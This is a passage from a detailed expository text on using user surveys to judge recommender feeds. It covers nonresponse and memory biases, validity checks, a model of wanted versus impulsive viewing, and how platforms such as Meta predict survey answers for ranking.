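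Google and TikTok use a model to estimate each person's probability of answering a survey, instead of sorting people into a few groups. An answer from someone with a predicted probability of 0.1% would count a thousand times, so Christakopoulou and colleagues capped the weights, which adds some bias but reduces noise. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell most among users who rarely answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most.

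*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain for surveys in TikTok's feed. In the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely, the original model correctly distinguished a disliked video from another one 71% of the time, and the weighted model did so 86% of the time. Researchers can check predictions only against answers they have, so this result covers reluctant users who did answer. People who never answer may differ from them.

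Randomised experiments do not remove the problem because, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out, the change under test can alter who responds. In the example above, suppose a new feed leaves everyone as glad as before but halves the response rate of heavy users to 2%. The raw score rises from 40% to 47%, and the company may mistake this for a real improvement. The company should first compare response rates between the two versions, then calculate the weights separately for each.

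### People who have quit

A survey inside the app can't reach people who have left, and weighting the answers can't correct for that. Their absence also makes the score rise over time. If 60 of 100 users are glad and 20 of the others quit, the share of glad users rises to 75% even though the product hasn't changed. LinkedIn had a milder version of this problem when it replaced its app. A year later, about 5% of users were still on the old one, and their activity and scores differed from those of other users.

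The company should therefore sample from a list of everyone who used the app during a past period, including those who have since deleted it. It should also choose a few hundred nonrespondents at random and follow up by telephone, offering them proper payment. If 300 of 400 answer, the margin of error is about six percentage points, but their answers may be more informative than those of ten thousand volunteers. Of the remedies here, only this follow-up collects evidence from nonrespondents instead of relying on an assumption about them.

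The way a company chooses whom to email also affects what a survey measures. If it draws 1% of the previous day's users each day, a daily user has a 26% chance of receiving the questionnaire within a month, while someone who opens the app once has a 1% chance. This sample works for estimating the share of evenings people are glad of, but it over-represents frequent users in an estimate of the share of people who are glad. To avoid this, LinkedIn sorts all members into random groups in advance and surveys one group a day.

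### What people remember

Even careful respondents have to rely on memory. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last moments. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that the length of the experience has little effect on their judgment. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, 1993), people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful for most. Asked which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one.

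In the best field experiment, *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the tip of the instrument rested in the rectum for up to three minutes before removal. The extra minutes made the procedure longer but hurt less than the usual ending. Patients given the longer procedure reported less pain at the end (1.7 out of 10, against 2.5) and remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9).

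That second difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the gaps between actual and ideal preferences for news articles described earlier. So changing the last minutes of a session could move a survey score as much as a real improvement in the session's content.

Duration neglect is a particular problem for surveys about feeds, because people often object to how long a session lasted. The correlation between the length of the procedure and remembered discomfort was only 0.10. If users remember scrolling in the same way, they will give similar scores to a half-hour session and a two-hour session whose best and last videos were equally good.

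Memory does not always fit the peak-end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33). *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation* (2020) found that the peak explained 43% of the variation in the breathlessness 47 people recalled from exercise, and that adding the end explained no more. Still, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022), a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration.

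A company can check for the problem by asking a small sample of users to rate random moments during a session and comparing these ratings with their answers the next day. If the last rating predicts the next day's answer much better than the average rating does, the ending has too much influence. Stating when the session began and ended, as the sample questionnaire does, should make duration harder to ignore. More specific questions may also help, since Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects on judgements of well-being depended on how general the question was. Neither remedy restores the lost detail. The concern here is that people may judge an evening that differs from the one they had, which is a separate matter from whether the remembering self should have authority.

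### The state in which people answer

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were hungry, and the delivery was due at one of the same two times. The figures show how many chose an unhealthy snack:

| | For delivery when hungry | For delivery after lunch |
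|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

The workers partly allowed for how they would feel in a week. But being hungry when they chose still added 22 percentage points in the first column and 16 in the second, although that hunger would have passed by the time the snack arrived. People who had just eaten made the opposite mistake if they underestimated how much they would want a chocolate bar later. A calm state can therefore bias answers too. Someone who answers a survey at nine in the morning, rested and busy, may have trouble imagining why she wanted an hour of silly videos after a hard shift.

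The snack study concerned choices about the future, so its numbers may not carry over to judgements of the past. A company can measure the effect in its own survey by sending the questionnaire at random hours of the day. If answers about similar sessions differ between morning and evening, it should report both. But it should not adjust for conditions that the session itself caused. If a user is tired because they scrolled until one in the morning, that tiredness belongs in their judgement of the session, unlike tiredness caused by a neighbour's barking dog.

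### Respectable answers and time already spent

People also adjust their answers to look good. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked university graduates about their academic history and checked the answers against the university's records. Graduates who answered online reported more unflattering facts, and reported them more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Emailed questionnaires therefore have an advantage over telephone calls, including the calls to nonrespondents recommended above.

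If the company suspects that people hide their regrets, it can use a *list experiment*. A random half of respondents sees four harmless statements, such as "I ate breakfast before eight", and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus "I was sorry about my time on the app yesterday". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% were sorry. If only 25% say so when asked directly, some people are hiding it. The method needs many respondents, and the company cannot match regret to individual logs because it cannot tell which respondents were sorry.

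Even in private, people may give answers to impress themselves. The subscriber who said he should be watching documentaries may have done this. A sign of the problem is a high score for a worthy category that people rarely pick even when they have time and energy. The sample questionnaire reduces the problem by asking about a particular evening and offering a limit that will actually be applied. But the company should not automatically mark these answers down, because people may value the category.

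Time already spent can push answers the other way. In an experiment by Aronson and Mills (1959), *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, some women had to read embarrassing passages aloud before they could join a discussion group. All the women then heard the same dull discussion, and those who had taken the embarrassing test rated it about a fifth higher than those who had taken a mild one. People dislike thinking they suffered for nothing, so someone who has just lost two hours to an app may persuade herself that she learned a lot. The effect may be weaker with an app, because watching one video after another takes little effort and doesn't require a decision to start each one.

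This bias is hard to detect in the logs because people also stay longer when they enjoy themselves. An experiment could show a random half of users a message after 30 minutes suggesting that they stop. If the other half stays longer and is happier with the time spent, the extra time may have been good or people may be justifying it, and their answers alone cannot show which. Asking about the future helps somewhat, because people can answer "Would you like to spend another evening this way?" without admitting that the last one was a waste.

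### Reported use, question order and fatigue

Researchers without access to logs often ask people how much they use an app. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry et al., 2021) found a correlation of only about 0.38 between reported and logged use. If the errors are random, they make real relationships look weaker, so a true correlation of −0.5 between time spent and endorsement would appear as about −0.19. If people who feel bad about an app also overestimate how long they spend on it, the errors create a false relationship. The remedy is to take durations from logs and use the survey only for what logs cannot record.

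Earlier questions can change later answers. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12) when the happiness question came first, but strongly correlated (0.66) when the dating question did. Later research has usually found smaller effects, so this result is closer to a worst case than a typical one. To limit such effects, the sample questionnaire puts its main question before the detailed ones. Where no order is obviously right, the company should randomise it, as Milli and colleagues did with the tweets from their two feeds.

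Long or frequent surveys wear people out. In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) varied the announced length and the order of the questions. Fewer people started the longer versions, and questions near the end got faster, shorter and more uniform answers. Short surveys can also go unanswered. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports that very few unpaid users of POPROX, a news recommender for research, answered weekly surveys, although the surveys were meant to be brief. LinkedIn waits at least 30 days before emailing the same person another survey, and at least 90 days before repeating the same one.

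Some tired respondents click at random, a problem Yu and colleagues say they have not solved. If a fifth of each group chooses between "glad" and "not glad" at random, a group that is 30% glad will appear 34% glad, and one that is 80% glad will appear 74% glad. The gap between the groups shrinks from 50 points to 40. Random clicking makes differences look smaller than they are, and weighting for nonresponse does not correct this.

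### Answering to steer the system

Users who know that a system learns from them may answer to influence it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player and 657 people. Every participant heard randomly chosen songs, but the researchers gave them different accounts of how the player learned. Those told that likes and dislikes counted more used these buttons an average of 11.7 times in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 times for those told that listening time counted more. Separately, people who expected personal recommendations at the end liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than people who did not.

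About 47% of participants also described doing something similar on real platforms, such as ignoring a song they enjoyed so the service would not play too many like it. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written replies. The experiment also tested buttons inside a player, so it does not show how people would answer an email the next morning. But the motive would be the same. A woman who thinks that answering "sorry" will make her favourite comedian disappear from her feed may answer "glad" about an evening she regrets.

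A user who expects her survey answers to change her feed may answer to steer it rather than to report what she thought of the things she saw last night. Her answer still helps the company decide what to show her next, but it is misleading as a report on last night. To find out how common steering is, a company could tell a random half of respondents that their answers will adjust their own feeds, tell the other half that the company will use them only to evaluate the service, and then do as it said. A difference between the two halves' answers would reveal steering. The simplest precaution is to keep the survey that measures endorsement separate from the one that trains the ranking, and to tell respondents so.

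### Three tests of validity

So many possible errors may suggest that the answers are worthless. Three tests can show whether they are.

The first check is to repeat the question. The company asks a few hundred randomly chosen respondents about the same session again two days later. The correlation between the two sets of answers is the measure's *reliability*. A low value points to random clicking, passing moods or judgements that people made up on the spot. A high value shows that answers are stable but not that they are accurate, because people may remember what they said the first time or give the respectable answer both times.

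The second test compares the answer with one to a differently worded question, such as "If you could have that hour back, would you use it differently?" Random error makes any such correlation look too low, and a standard formula corrects for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the two questions correlate at 0.30 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.30/√(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55. The questions then overlap considerably but do not measure the same thing, and the company should interview users to find out how they differ. It should also ask users whether they regret something the app cannot have affected, such as yesterday's lunch. If people who regret using the app regret their lunch just as much, the survey is mostly measuring their mood.

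The third and most demanding test is whether answers predict later choices that people make away from the feed. Redelmeier and colleagues followed their patients for a median of 5.3 years. Of those who had ranked the procedure as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% came back for another, compared with 64% of those who had ranked it as the least bad. The pain that patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they returned. Their flawed memories thus predicted the later decision better than an accurate record of the moment did.

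For an app, the same test would compare people who used it for the same length of time and check whether those who regretted it were more likely to set lower limits, turn off autoplay or delete the app afterwards. Returning to the app the next evening would not count, since habit may explain it. Answering the survey may prompt people to set a limit, so the company should offer the same settings to a random group that never received the survey. If regret predicts none of these choices, the company has little reason to trust the score.

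### Behaviour is biased too

Engagement logs can have the same faults as survey answers. Listeners in Cen and colleagues' study changed their behaviour to suit what they believed about the system, so even a like is partly a signal to it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) examines users who stop at an item out of curiosity, lose interest and put up with it anyway, which a log would record as attention. Its evidence comes from two large surveys, so this criticism of logs also depends on what people say. Mood and tiredness affect what people watch at least as much as they affect survey answers.

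The reply is correct, and logs also have one clear advantage: they include the 99% who never answer. But a larger log does not make watch time a better measure of whether people are glad they watched, just as a larger mailing does not make volunteers representative. Which source is more misleading depends on the decision:

| Decision | Survey errors that matter most | How behaviour could mislead |
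|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two versions of a feed | A change in who responds; a change in how sessions end | The version that is harder to stop using gets more watch time |
| Publishing the share of users who are glad | Nonresponse; missing former users; respectable answers | Logs contain no such judgement |
| Deciding which topics to show more often | Aspirational and strategic answers | People click on things out of curiosity or anger |
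| Finding out whether people stay too long | Duration neglect; justification of time spent | Every extra minute looks like approval |
| Following a product over several years | The departure of unhappy users | Habit looks like loyalty |

Errors that affect both versions of a feed equally mostly cancel out when a company compares them. If the survey overstates the share of users who are glad by ten percentage points for both versions, the difference between the versions is still right, but a published claim that 60% of users are glad would be ten points too high.

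The size of the possible error also matters. Suppose that turning off autoplay reduces watch time by 8% and raises weighted endorsement by 12 points. The fall in watch time is weak evidence of whether users are better served, because people would watch less whether autoplay had been keeping them against their wishes or saving them a tap. If the company finds that nonresponse could plausibly account for 4 of the 12 points, it can still conclude that endorsement rose. If endorsement had risen by only 3 points, nonresponse could account for the whole rise, so the company should phone some of the people who did not answer before deciding.

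## Telling wanted use from unwanted use in the results

A company changes the feed in its video app, and the average session grows from five videos to ten. Users may be getting more of what they came for, or they may be finding it harder to stop. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model in which both can happen, and worked out what a company could learn by combining its logs with other data. They assume that the company wants only to serve its users, so anything that goes wrong in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

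### A session with two selves

The model splits the user into a reflective self, which looks ahead, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe a session:

- v, the *value* per item, is what the reflective self gains on average from an item while it still wants more.
- W, the *outside option*, is what the user would have gained from doing something else in the time one item takes.
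- q, the *span*, is the probability after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- p, the *moreishness*, is the probability that an item makes the user take another on impulse.

The impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

While the reflective self still wants more, each item brings v and costs W. This part of the session always includes a first item, includes a second with probability q and a third with probability q², and so lasts 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items bring nothing but still cost W. The user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse, so this part lasts p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two parts gives

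expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user anticipates both parts before opening the app. If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't open it, so there is no session to log.

With W = 1 and v = 3, four versions of the feed compare as follows:

| Feed | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
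| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer span | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.8 | 10/11 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both double the average session, but one doubles what the user gains and the other halves it.

An analyst who looked at every session length, not only the average, would notice that 10% of sessions on the longer-span feed end after one video, compared with 3% on the moreish feed. But this doesn't solve the problem in general, because swapping p and q doesn't change the distribution of lengths. A feed with q = 5/6 and p = 0.8 would produce the same distribution of session lengths as the moreish feed but give the user 8 instead of 5. The value per item, v, doesn't affect length as long as the user keeps coming.

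If the company keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 10/11, where the user gains nothing. If p rises any further, she quits. The company sees months of growth, then loses the user when her sessions are longest.

### When longer sessions are good news

A company usually cannot change one of these numbers alone. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations it can offer a *content manifold*, and compare some manifolds to junk food and others to salad. They prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, then compared with the best feed it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

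In the second possibility, the user stays longer without acting on impulse. Raghavan (2022), in a summary also titled *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. If she finds one clear video worth 10, she leaves after that single item with a utility of 9. If she finds a series of confusing videos worth 2 each, with a span of 0.8, she watches five and ends with a utility of 5.

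Maximising session length is fairly safe if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, value, v, always lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best feed gives the user a utility of 10 in sessions of five videos. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' bound, maximising session length then gives the user at most about 1.3 less utility than the best feed. If p can reach 0.5, the bound rises to about 4.1.

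Moreish content may also be better. Starting from the original feed, suppose that each increase of 0.1 in p also adds 0.1 to v. Utility then rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when p is 0.55, and falls after that. Sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.94, when they last nearly 20 videos and utility is zero. So until p reaches 0.55, longer sessions mean a happier user.

A company can also lose value because a click doesn't measure how much someone gained from a video. In an invented example, a home page has room for two videos, and each visitor watches at most one. Comedy is worth 2 to everyone. Birdwatching films are worth 20 to one viewer in ten and nothing to the rest. Each video of a kind the viewer likes has a 50% chance of appealing to her on a given evening. With two comedies on the page, 75% of visits lead to a click and the average value is 1.5. With one comedy and one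 birdwatching film, clicks fall to 52.5%, but the average value rises to 1.95.

A company that maximises clicks from day to day will show everyone two comedies and never discover the birdwatchers, who click on comedies as often as anyone else. If it accepted fewer clicks during each viewer's first five visits, it would find 97% of the birdwatchers. It could then show them two birdwatching films and everyone else two comedies. Clicks would return to 75%, and the average value would be about 2.8, nearly twice what it was at the start.

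### Plotting survey scores against session length

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest telling the longer-span feed from the moreish one by asking users to rate their sessions and plotting the average score against session length. They have in mind a survey right after the session, but the next-day survey recommended earlier would suit the model better.

On the longer-span feed, p is 0 and the user wants every video, so the expected score after t videos is (v − W)t. When p is above 0 and differs from q, the expected score is

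v × [t·bᵗ/(bᵗ − 1) − 1/(b − 1)] − Wt, where b = q/p

The part in square brackets is the number of videos the user is likely to have wanted in a session of length t. For the two feeds with average sessions of ten videos, the scores are:

| Videos in the session | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, longer-span feed | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Score, moreish feed | 2 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

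On the moreish feed, scores rise at first as sessions get longer, because a user who watches ten videos is more likely to have wanted a lot than a user who watches two. Beyond about 25 videos, most of the extra viewing is unwanted, and scores fall.

The fall is hard to observe because long sessions are rare. Of 10,000 answers from a random sample of sessions on the moreish feed, only about 370 would come from sessions longer than 25 videos, and about 30 from sessions longer than 40. A company that wants to use this test should therefore survey a larger share of its long sessions than of its short ones. It should also look for an actual fall rather than a levelling off, because even a steady rise will level off on a scale that ends at "very glad".

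A rising curve doesn't rule out unwanted use either. When v is more than twice W, as it is here, the theorem implies that scores keep rising with length whenever q is greater than p. A feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.85 meets these conditions, although more than a third of the videos people watch on it are unwanted. Scores must eventually fall only if p is greater than q, so the test detects severe moreishness but can miss the moderate kind.

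Differences between users can also hide a fall in happiness after longer sessions. If people who love the app have long sessions and people who merely tolerate it have short ones, the combined curve may rise even though each person is less happy after staying longer. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) reports a week-long field study in which 104 people encountered three kinds of interruption while scrolling through short videos. How people responded depended on their capacity for self-regulation, so moreishness probably differs between users too. The remedy is to compare long and short sessions by the same person. This should leave enough variation to study, since Ahmed and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people.

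A company that runs many experiments can more simply check whether the changes that lengthened sessions also raised survey scores. Because it assigned users to each version at random, enthusiasts and reluctant users are about equally common in each group. If the changes that lengthened sessions usually lowered scores, the company should rely less on engagement.

### Active users, breaks and autoplay

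The number of people who use the app is a second clue, because people with better outside options leave when a feed becomes moreish. For example, four users with outside options of 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5 all use the original feed and watch five videos each. On the moreish feed, expected utility is 15 − 10W, which is negative for the two users with the best outside options. They leave, and the other two watch ten videos each. Average session length doubles, but total viewing stays at 20 videos and half the users are gone. A company that measures session length only among active users would count this as a success.

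Suggesting breaks is a more direct test. Suppose the app replaces one video in six with a suggestion to stop. The suggestion takes as long as a video and has no value, but it never triggers the impulse or uses up the wish for more. In the model, a mixture of items behaves like a single feed with the average p, q and v. On the original feed, users still watch five videos, and their utility falls from 10 to 9 because the breaks waste some time. On the moreish feed, users watch about seven videos instead of ten, and their utility rises from 5 to 6.7. A large drop in viewing when breaks are added therefore suggests that many people were staying on impulse.

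Switching on autoplay could show which kinds of content are moreish. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, Kleinberg and colleagues would infer that gossip is more moreish. They acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about what a feature does. Autoplay also saves people a tap, and a break between videos may just annoy them, so a company should check survey scores before deciding that the extra viewing was unwanted.

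The number of thumbnails on a page is harder to interpret. If each one has a 20% chance of triggering an impulse, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. But five thumbnails also give the reflective self a better selection. In an extension of the model, the number that maximises viewing tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which the number that maximises viewing is lower, because a user with more options becomes choosier and leaves sooner.

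### Why regretted time is a poor target

A company can estimate moreishness, p, by asking people how much they wanted to watch and comparing the answers with its logs. If users wanted five videos on average and watched ten, the average overrun is five. In the model, the average overrun equals p/(1 − p), so p is 5/6.

Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was more closely related to overrunning than to session length. When their model controlled for overrunning, the estimated effect of length fell by half. But participants reported the overrun and the regret in the same short survey, so a bad mood could have raised both. The median session also lasted only 1.4 minutes. In addition, a straight-line model cannot show whether satisfaction rises and then falls.

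Minimising regretted time would be a mistake even if the company could measure it perfectly. People who never open the app regret no time on it, so the company could eliminate regretted time by driving everyone away. Minimising it can also favour the worse of two feeds that people do use. The original feed has no unwanted videos and a utility of 10. A feed with q = 0.9 and p = 5/6 has five unwanted videos per session, but its ten wanted ones leave the user with a utility of 15. On the feed where value and moreishness rise together, eliminating unwanted videos would also leave the user worse off, since the user does best with about 1.2 of them per session.

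### How far the assumptions hold

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which is one side of the philosophical dispute described earlier. Suppose that the hospital receptionist who watches a dating show after work gains 1 from each video she watches on impulse, as much as from anything else she might do that evening. The five "unwanted" videos on the moreish feed then no longer reduce her utility, which is 10 instead of 5. The formula can't determine whether her gain from those videos should count.

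Users in the model also predict their own behaviour accurately, but real users may not. If someone believes that p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95, she expects to watch four unwanted videos and get a utility of 6. She actually watches 19 and gets −9, and if she doesn't learn from this, she returns the next day. The option to quit then no longer limits the harm, and a company that maximises session length can leave users worse off than if the app did not exist.

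Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) object in *System-2 Recommenders* that real users come some of the time, rather than always or never. In their model, each session makes another visit more likely through an impulse that fades quickly and a benefit that fades slowly. In most of their simulations, the impulse has fallen to 2% of its initial strength by the time the benefit has fallen to 37%. They prove that, under certain conditions, a company could tell the two apart using when people return and what they saw before.

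Agarwal and colleagues' method would let a company estimate utility without a survey, but the evidence for it so far comes only from simulated data. One of its conditions is that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which isn't true of a feed that learns from every visit. The method also leaves out long-term addiction, so it could count someone who returns every night from habit as a satisfied user.

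The assumption that items are independent and come from the same mixture throughout a session fits some apps better than others. Guo and colleagues found that TikTok users mostly watched recommended videos throughout a session. Instagram users tended to start with messages and posts from accounts they followed, which they seldom regretted, and then drift towards activities they valued less. Scores on Instagram could therefore fall as sessions get longer because the later content is worse, even if people feel no stronger impulse to continue. In that case, improving the later recommendations might help more than adding breaks. Steadily declining interest is less of a problem for the model. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and the modelled users behaved in much the same way.

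The outside option also changes during the day. On the moreish feed, raising W from 1 to 1.5 lowers utility from 5 to 0, although the videos and the user's tastes stay the same. This may be why Ahmed and colleagues found more regret at night, even after accounting for longer sessions. Their estimate for sessions after productivity apps pointed the same way but was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A company should compare long and short sessions at the same time of day, because otherwise it may attribute the harm of lost sleep to session length.

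Finally, the test treats survey answers as a noisy measure of utility, although memory and nonresponse can distort them systematically. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) points to another possible distortion. In its model, an item has an inherent value, called enrichment, and an immediate appeal, called temptation. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterwards, but enrichment counts for more in the rating.

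For instance, suppose a prank video has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10, while a science video has 6 and 2. If enrichment gets a quarter of the weight when people choose, the prank video scores 8 and the science video 3. If it gets three quarters of the weight when they rate, the science video scores 5 and the prank video 4. The ratings put the two videos in the right order but show a gap of 1, where the difference in enrichment is 4. Anwar and colleagues assume, without testing it, that ratings are more reflective than choices. If temptation does affect ratings in this way, moreish sessions will score too high, and the curve will turn down later than it should.

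## Predicting endorsement and ranking by it

A company that has surveyed its users still has to rank millions of items it never asked about. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, users answer a questionnaire about fewer than one view in 10,000, according to figures in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The company has to estimate how users would have answered about the rest. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that predicting these answers sounds ridiculous but takes the same technology as predicting whether someone will click.

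### From a few thousand answers to a score for every item

The process usually has six steps:

1. Collect. The company asks a random sample of users about what they saw, and stores each answer with the logs from that moment.
2. Weight. It counts answers from people who seldom respond more heavily, to reduce nonresponse bias.
3. Train. It fits a model that predicts the answer from features it has for every item, such as the topic, the user's history and the predicted chance of a like.
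4. Calibrate. It checks the predictions against answers it held back. Among videos with a predicted 70% chance of a "glad" answer, about 70% of the answers should be "glad", and if only 60% are, the company lowers such predictions.
5. Add. It gives the prediction a weight in the ranking formula.
6. Test. It assigns users at random to the old or the new formula and compares their survey answers, engagement and retention.

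A few thousand answers can be enough for the third step because the platform's main model has already learned from billions of clicks and views. The new model only has to learn how to combine the main model's predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it computes

z = −0.5 + 1.5 × P(watches to the end) − 20 × P(taps "not interested")

and turns z into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two videos each have a 60% chance that the user watches to the end. The first has a 2% chance of a "not interested" tap, which gives z = 0 and a predicted endorsement of 50%. The second has a 7% chance, which gives z = −1 and a prediction of 27%. The survey answers have taught the model how much a rare sign of annoyance should count against a common sign of attention.

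The test in the last step has to run long enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change at YouTube that lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's.

### How the weight changes the order

Suppose the company scores each item as

score = engagement + w × endorsement

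where both quantities are predicted probabilities and w is the weight on endorsement. Three invented items then score as follows:

| Item | Engagement | Endorsement | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Order | | | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, B, A |

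B overtakes A when w passes 0.25, and C takes first place when w passes 0.33. If the user sees only the top item, raising w from 0 to 0.5 cuts the chance of engagement from 30% to 10% and raises the chance of endorsement from 20% to 90%. The survey data cannot determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

Real predictions are rarely so far apart. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers, though some have a higher one. If half of all answers are "glad", the predictions of a calibrated model with a correlation of 0.2 have a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of them fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose A, B and C get 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 instead. At w = 0.5 the order is A, B, C again, and C comes first only when w exceeds 2. A company can therefore announce that it ranks by survey answers even if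 the survey term barely changes the order.

Weak predictions are still useful when there are many candidates to choose from. If the predictions follow a bell curve, showing only the top tenth would raise the share of "glad" answers from 50% to about 68%. Several platforms at the workshop had found that the same model's performance varied by subject, for example between cats and politics, so a company may need to collect more answers about the subjects it predicts badly.

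### Meta's survey model for Reels

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which helps rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. The company asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse, and converts each to yes or no before training the model.

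The main ranking model predicts many kinds of action at once. UTIS is a much smaller model on top of it, in what Meta calls a "Perception Layer". It takes the main model's predictions as inputs, along with features describing the user's behaviour, the video and signs of interest. Meta describes the output as the probability that the user is satisfied with the video, although the question is only about interests. A football fan may agree that a clip of his team's defeat matches his interests and still be sorry he watched it.

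Meta uses the predictions at two stages. In the final ranking, it gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost and demotes those with a low one. Earlier, when gathering candidate videos, it uses the predictions to revise its profile of each user's interests. It also trains some of the models that find candidates so that they reproduce UTIS's predictions, a technique called *knowledge distillation*. The survey therefore also affects which videos the system considers.

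Meta compared UTIS with the rule of thumb it had used to guess users' interests:

| Measure | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos it classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of the matches it predicted that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of the real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the comparison were real matches. Labelling every video "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. UTIS is about 11 percentage points more accurate than labelling every video "no match". Out of 1,000 videos, it would predict roughly 411 matches, of which 260 would be right, and would miss another 133.

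In live tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that people saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. This is good evidence that the predictions improve the ratings people give in the feed. Meta reports no survey from the next day, so we don't know whether people were happier with their evening as a whole.

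### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), another group at Meta, chose a survey question for its connection to retention. In *Retentive Relevance*, they asked users right after a video how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, and about as many for each of two other questions: whether the video was worth the user's time, and how well it matched the user's interests. The survey could follow any video, including one the user had skipped.

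The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would watch videos on the platform the next day. Their model used 28 days of past behaviour, activity on the day itself and other data, and was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%. Adding either of the other answers made no significant difference (78.0% for "worth your time" and 78.2% for interests). For people with little history on the platform, the answer about returning raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

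A gain of five points from one answer about one video is surprisingly large. The question names the platform, so the answer probably reflects how attached someone is to the app as well as what they thought of the video. A person who opens the app every day can truthfully answer "very likely" after a dull clip. Including past behaviour in the model should remove some of this effect, but any attachment it misses would help the answer predict return while making it a poor guide to which video to show. Comparing one person's answers about several videos would help separate their attachment to the app from their opinion of each video.

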